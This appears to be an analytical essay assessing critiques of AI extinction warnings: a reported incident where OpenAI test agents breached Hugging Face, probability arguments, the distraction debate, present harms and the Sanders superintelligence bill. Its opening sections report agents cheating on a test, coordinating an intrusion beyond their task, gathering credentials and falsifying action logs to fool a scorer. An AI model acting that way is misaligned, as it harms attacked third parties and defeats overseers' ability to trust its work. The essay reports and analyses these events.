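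The agents were trying to pass a test that included 198 exercises no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of these were impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They could work out the answers easily enough, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers reached by the wrong method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. This was unnecessary, because the scorer OpenAI was using did not check the method.

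According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack joined in anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help the others.

Phillips writes that the agents tried to cover their tracks, which is true only in a narrow sense. At least 20% of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer, not to hide from people.

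The way the episode became public gives some reason to doubt that OpenAI exaggerated it to advertise its models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the intrusion to its own agents. OpenAI admitted its part five days later and afterwards published a long technical report that, as Platformer notes, nobody had required.

### Poor management and misbehaving agents

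Phillips counts the break-in as evidence that the risk is real. Marx's podcast, Tech Won't Save Us, presented a different view in November, in his interview with the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio. The notes to the episode, *Don't Fear the "Rogue" AI* (2026), treat "rogue AI" as a narrative and attribute the problems behind it to technology companies' "poor systems management".

OpenAI managed this poorly. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July cleared the board without realising its importance, and the tests resumed. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating had become more common while it was training a predecessor of the model chiefly responsible, and that the training had then reinforced the cheating.

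But poor management better explains how the agents got out than why they tried. They would probably have stayed inside if the isolation had been sound or if they had not had a habit of cheating. OpenAI blames both its safeguards and its models' behaviour, and in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) researchers warn that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

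The two readings are therefore compatible. If anything, the podcast's reading gives AI safety writers another reason to worry, because the companies that failed to contain these agents plan to build much stronger ones.

Marx and Salvaggio have a better case on responsibility. The security company Malwarebytes (2026) wrote that the break-in did not mean the AI had acted with intent "in the human sense". Calling an agent "rogue" can make a company's negligence sound like the agent's crime, a shifting of blame that Gebru described to Marx in 2023. The incident also involved a hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) stresses that models are most capable of such attacks when someone has removed their safeguards. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about the products customers use.

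The records are also relevant to Seymour's claim that a language model cannot develop new aims. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own exercises and began collecting passwords and access that might help the group, an aim nobody at OpenAI had given them. But the agents showed little of the self-preservation that Seymour had in mind. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help others.

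### From disobedience to extinction

A break-in is a long way from human extinction, which depends on several further steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years, a 30% chance that it then acts seriously against its makers' wishes, and a 20% chance that, if it does, it kills everyone. Multiplying these gives a 3% chance of extinction, and none of the steps assumes that the AI is sentient.

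Suppose the events of 2026 persuade somebody to raise the chance of superintelligence to 90% and the chance of disobedience to 60%. The risk of extinction rises to about 11%. But if the same person thinks a disobedient superintelligence has only a 1% chance of killing everyone, the risk is about 0.5%, however good AI becomes at mathematics. These numbers are invented, but to say "never", Marx must show that at least one of the chances is practically zero. He has argued mostly about capability, where the evidence has moved against him.

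El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, goes further than Marx by testing each link in the extinction argument against the record of 2023 to 2025. The Hugging Face incident and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came after that period, so the links about capability and disobedience need testing again.

The last link is the least settled. Phillips quotes the magazine publisher Nathan Robinson, who asked how AI would kill literally everyone: "What's the mechanism?" Marcus asks the same question. Unlike Marx, he expects superintelligence eventually, but he doubts that machines are trying to take over the world or will do so soon. He says he has never seen a convincing explanation of how a motive and superior intelligence would wipe out a whole species. The best attempt he knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and he finds it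 weakest where it describes how AI would kill everyone.

When asked for a detailed account of how AI would kill everyone, AI safety writers often answer that nobody can predict how a stronger chess player will win, only that they will. That is a fair reply, but checkmate is known to be possible in chess, whereas nobody knows whether intelligence alone is enough to kill eight billion people who are scattered across the world and fighting back.

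Marcus takes the danger seriously. In 2024 he was ready to bet a lot that language models were close to their limits, but he would not "bet the entire species on it". He wrote that even a 5% chance he was wrong was reason to start preparing immediately, and he wanted a global treaty. The Riemann proof suggests that he would have lost the bet, so his caution now looks wise.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that a very capable AI would transform the world quickly. They chart views of AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, and they place themselves high on both axes. They expect AI to keep improving fast, but they argue that people and organisations change slowly and will limit how quickly it transforms society. They also see a widening gap between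 AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and criticized both utopians and pessimists for treating it as something like a separate species.

Marx could accept most of this and still reject predictions of extinction, and his argument would no longer depend on AI being weak. But he would have to stop treating the whole subject as science fiction. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences against AI's risks, including alignment, and they say society's resilience is the most neglected of these defences.

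The bottlenecks they describe slow AI most when it waits for permission. A hospital may take years to adopt a new diagnostic system, but Hugging Face never agreed to let OpenAI's agents in. The agents did run into other limits. Many runs simply ended, including those of the attack's main coordinators, and OpenAI began stopping the rest after a security alert on 19 July. By then, eleven days had passed since the agents rebuilt their message board, and a more capable system might need less time.

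## Do extinction warnings draw attention from present harms?

### The harms Marx puts first

While Coxon's resignation was getting heavy news coverage, Marx was writing about people AI had already hurt. His main example is a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, the shooter killed their mother and brother, then went to the local secondary school and killed five students and a teacher.

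Marx relies on reporting by the Wall Street Journal and Mother Jones. Some OpenAI employees had worried about violent scenarios the future shooter was exploring with ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the account, but its leaders decided not to alert the authorities. The shooter had a second account that OpenAI did not ban, and Marx writes that the shooter used it to plan the attack with ChatGPT's help over the next eight months. Victims and their families have filed dozens of lawsuits against OpenAI, and the province has sued too. Marx says OpenAI could have stopped the shooting. He also mentions a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025 after planning the attack with ChatGPT.

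In *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, a July article for The Nation, Marx (2026) worries that dependence on chatbots weakens critical thinking and cuts people off from friends and family. He adds that chatbots can coach people towards suicide, and that image generators let anyone make sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

Marx's book *Hyperscale* is about hyperscale data centers, the very large computing facilities that companies build to train and run AI models. In it, he accuses technology companies of taking energy and drinking water from vulnerable communities. The book's website calls the greatest threat "a global environmental disaster already in the making", not AI overlords. In Democracy Now!'s *Hyperscale* (2026), an interview about the book, he said that companies which posed as climate leaders in 2019 and 2020 had since abandoned their climate targets to pursue generative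 AI. Some could not connect new data centers to the local grid, so they turned to building gas plants on site. In the July article, he also lists harms to neighbours, including higher power bills, high-voltage lines across their land and the constant hum of cooling equipment.

Marx considers the forecast that AI will eliminate vast numbers of jobs another of the industry's exaggerations. In his view, the harm to workers comes from employers, who in many cases use AI as an excuse for layoffs they already wanted to make to cut costs. In the episode *We All Suffer From OpenAI's Pursuit of Scale*, Marx (2025) and the journalist Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, discussed a related complaint that OpenAI, in pursuing scale at all costs, acts as an empire that exploits people and the environment.

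The July article gives no figure for how many layoffs are of this kind. Some employers who say they are replacing staff with AI may be telling the truth, since AI agents can now often finish a day's programming on their own, but the workers have lost their jobs in either case.

### What counts as distraction

All of these harms could be serious even if extinction warnings did not contribute to them. Marx himself says that companies dropped their climate targets to build data centers, not because of extinction warnings.

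Extinction warnings distract from present harms if they divert attention, money or lawmaking that would otherwise have gone to those harms. Neglect of present harms is not enough to show this, since people might have neglected them without the warnings. A fall in present harms' share of attention is not enough either.

Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories about AI a week, six of them about present harms. After a wave of extinction warnings, it runs twenty, eight of them about present harms. The share about present harms has fallen from 60% to 40%, but the number has risen by two. Whether the warnings drew attention from present harms depends on how many such stories the newspaper would have run without them. If it would have run nine, the warnings displaced one, but if it would have stayed at six, they may have added two.

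The same problem arises with money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors who support the AI safety movement have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade. That money could have paid for a lot of help for deepfake victims, but a donor motivated by fear of extinction might otherwise have given to malaria research or kept the money.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, questions a version of the critique in which talk of extinction brings hype and investment, which then distract from real harms. It offers a simpler explanation for why the talk and the investment grew together: ChatGPT attracted the money, and the rush to build more powerful systems made people more worried about extinction. It also points out that companies' recent public statements show strong concern about immediate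 harms that could damage their brands. This counts against the idea that companies want attention only on the distant future, although a company may talk about a harm without doing much to stop it.

Whether extinction warnings draw attention from present harms has to be tested separately for public concern, press coverage and lawmaking. A survey can measure what people worry about, but not what newspapers print or what legislatures have time for.

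### What people worry about

The best direct test concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people (9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain), run between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

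Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent across topics, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

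The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows their effect on ratings of present harms, compared with the control group. A low p-value means a difference this large would be unusual if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The adjustment accounts for the large number of hypotheses in the study.

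| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
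| Impact if they happen (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of these numbers is negative, and most would be if the headlines had distracted people. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction thought present harms would matter somewhat less, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. They also found that people considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely, whichever headlines they had read.

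This is good evidence against the idea that hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about deepfakes or job losses. But reading five headlines in an online survey is much less exposure than the weeks of coverage in September 2026. Survey respondents could also give both kinds of harm a ten, whereas a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose which to discuss. Hoes made a more cautious claim than the paper's title when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present problems.

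Voters' rejection of data centers in November fits the experiments' results. It came two months after Coxon's post, so the warnings had evidently not stopped people from worrying about their power bills.

### What the press covers

Marx's September essay is mainly a complaint about journalists, and the experiments provide little evidence about them. Marx does not offer a count of stories about extinction and about present harms. A proper test would count both before and after 7 September and compare the change with earlier surges in AI news.

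Marx's own sources make the strongest version of the complaint hard to believe. The Guardian reported British Columbia's lawsuit on 22 September, and Mother Jones published its account of the shooter's second ChatGPT account two days later, both at the height of the extinction coverage. They gave Marx the material for his essay, though other investigations may have gone unwritten because reporters were busy with Coxon.

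Awareness of present harms may also have helped extinction warnings find an audience. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who admires *Hyperscale*, asks in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) why Coxon's warning reached people when similar ones in 2023 were easier to dismiss. Part of his answer is that people now know more about how AI companies behave, what their products have already done and how data centers harm the places around them.

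### What lawmakers do

The evidence is thinnest for legislatures, which matter most to Marx's argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the question as unsettled. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented harms. It contrasts their argument with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which do not show how institutions set their agendas, spend money and direct regulators.

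Some lawmakers share Marx's worry. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from immediate problems such as cyber attacks and child abuse material. The committee did not rule out catastrophe. Its warning suggests that lawmakers had heard of the distraction critique, but it isn't evidence that anyone had been distracted.

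The US Congress has done little about either kind of harm. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that lawmakers have struggled to agree even on modest AI rules and that President Trump has resisted more oversight. Those obstacles and the companies' lobbying would hinder a law on chatbots and violence even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

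States have done more. WNYC's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers* reported that New York had passed a moratorium on new data centers and that fourteen other states had considered restrictions. This was before Coxon resigned but three years after extinction warnings first reached a mass audience, so the earlier warnings did not stop New York from acting, though they might have slowed it down. To find out, researchers would have to compare hearings, bills and budgets in places where the warnings dominated politics with those in similar places where they did not.

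### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders is a useful test case because he has campaigned on both present harms and the risk of extinction. In December 2025 he became the first member of Congress to demand a halt to the construction of AI data centers, and in March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to impose one. In September he and Casar followed it with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

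The second bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any AI that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before release. Cappelletti reports that penalties could reach 20 years in prison. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) explains that the government would also have to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence worldwide.

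Marx criticized the bill on the news programme Democracy Now! on 15 October. Goodman (2026), in *Regulation Should Target AI’s Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities*, quotes him calling the idea that AI might decide to wipe out humanity "a mix of science fiction and delusion". He also called it "a very effective way to distract from the real harms".

Marx explained what he thinks Sanders gets wrong in a July article, written before Sanders announced this bill. He praised the data center moratorium but complained that Sanders's other proposals responded to the industry's own exaggerations. His example was a nine-minute video in which Sanders interviewed Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about privacy and democracy, and Claude mostly confirmed what the questions suggested. He wrote that Sanders listens to the companies, and he preferred Ocasio-Cortez because she listens to experts and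 victims. She had warned about chatbots and psychosis and worked to give victims of deepfakes a way to hold the perpetrators to account.

The comparison does not help the distraction critique as much as Marx suggests. Sanders, the one who worries about extinction, was the first member of Congress to call for a data center moratorium, and Ocasio-Cortez is his partner on that bill. His *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* also discusses the economy, the environment and children's upbringing before superintelligence. Critics can fairly dispute the proportions. On Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the podcast she hosts with Bender, Hanna complained that Sanders made only "asides" about actual harm. He might also have spent September promoting the moratorium if he had not been promoting a ban on superintelligence. But neither bill was close to becoming law, so the ban did not stop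 the moratorium from being enacted.

Supporters of the bill can also reply that one law can deal with both kinds of harm. A department that approves advanced AI before release could test whether a chatbot helps people plan violence as well as whether it tries to escape. It could also require companies to tell the police about dangerous users, a step OpenAI's leaders decided against before Tumbler Ridge. A pause on advanced AI would probably also weaken the case for building so many data centers. Phillips similarly appeals to the left, asking unions and regulators to work together against AI's dangers.

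Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits that the bill would ban. This is a serious complaint about a law that could send people to prison. But if it is correct, the bill may affect today's products more than Marx's criticism implies.

Marx gives part of an answer in the July article, where he wrote that good policy requires "properly understanding" the real harms. He does not spell out the rest there, but he could argue that a department set up to look for superintelligence would hire the wrong experts and run the wrong tests. It might certify that a chatbot cannot overthrow the government without checking what the chatbot tells lonely teenagers. This is a reasonable worry about how the department would work, but Congress could address it by writing duties about users, workers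 and the environment into the law. It doesn't show that a single law can't cover both extinction risk and present harms.

### Fear as fuel for the movement

Merchant suggests in the subtitle of his 12 September article that the idea of extinction "may help fuel the movement against" big technology companies, a possibility that the distraction critique leaves out. For example, someone who first takes an interest in AI because of Coxon may later attend a meeting about a data center. Merchant still agrees with Marx that AI will not exterminate humanity, and he has himself accused the industry of "doom marketing". He thinks people should worry about the companies, which build tools for mass surveillance and sell software meant to replace workers.

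Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that those about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more readily. These findings support Marx's advice about what to emphasise, but they also make it less likely that extinction warnings distract from present harms, because a message that fails to move people cannot draw many of them away from other issues. However, the test took place almost a year before Coxon's post reached millions of people, and the public may respond differently now.

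Merchant soon sounded less hopeful. On 24 September, he wrote in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (Merchant, 2026) that the story was pushing aside even Trump's vision of AI as a tool of national power, while leaving Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". The two articles are compatible, since a story can bring people into a movement and also raise the value of the companies they oppose.

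When Marx makes the distraction claim in his essay the next day, he does not consider whether fear of extinction might help his own side by drawing new recruits. His other writing suggests the objection that it matters what those recruits ask for. People who join because they fear a rogue superintelligence might drop their opposition once the companies promised to build it safely, and the town next to the data center would still have the noise and the gas plant.
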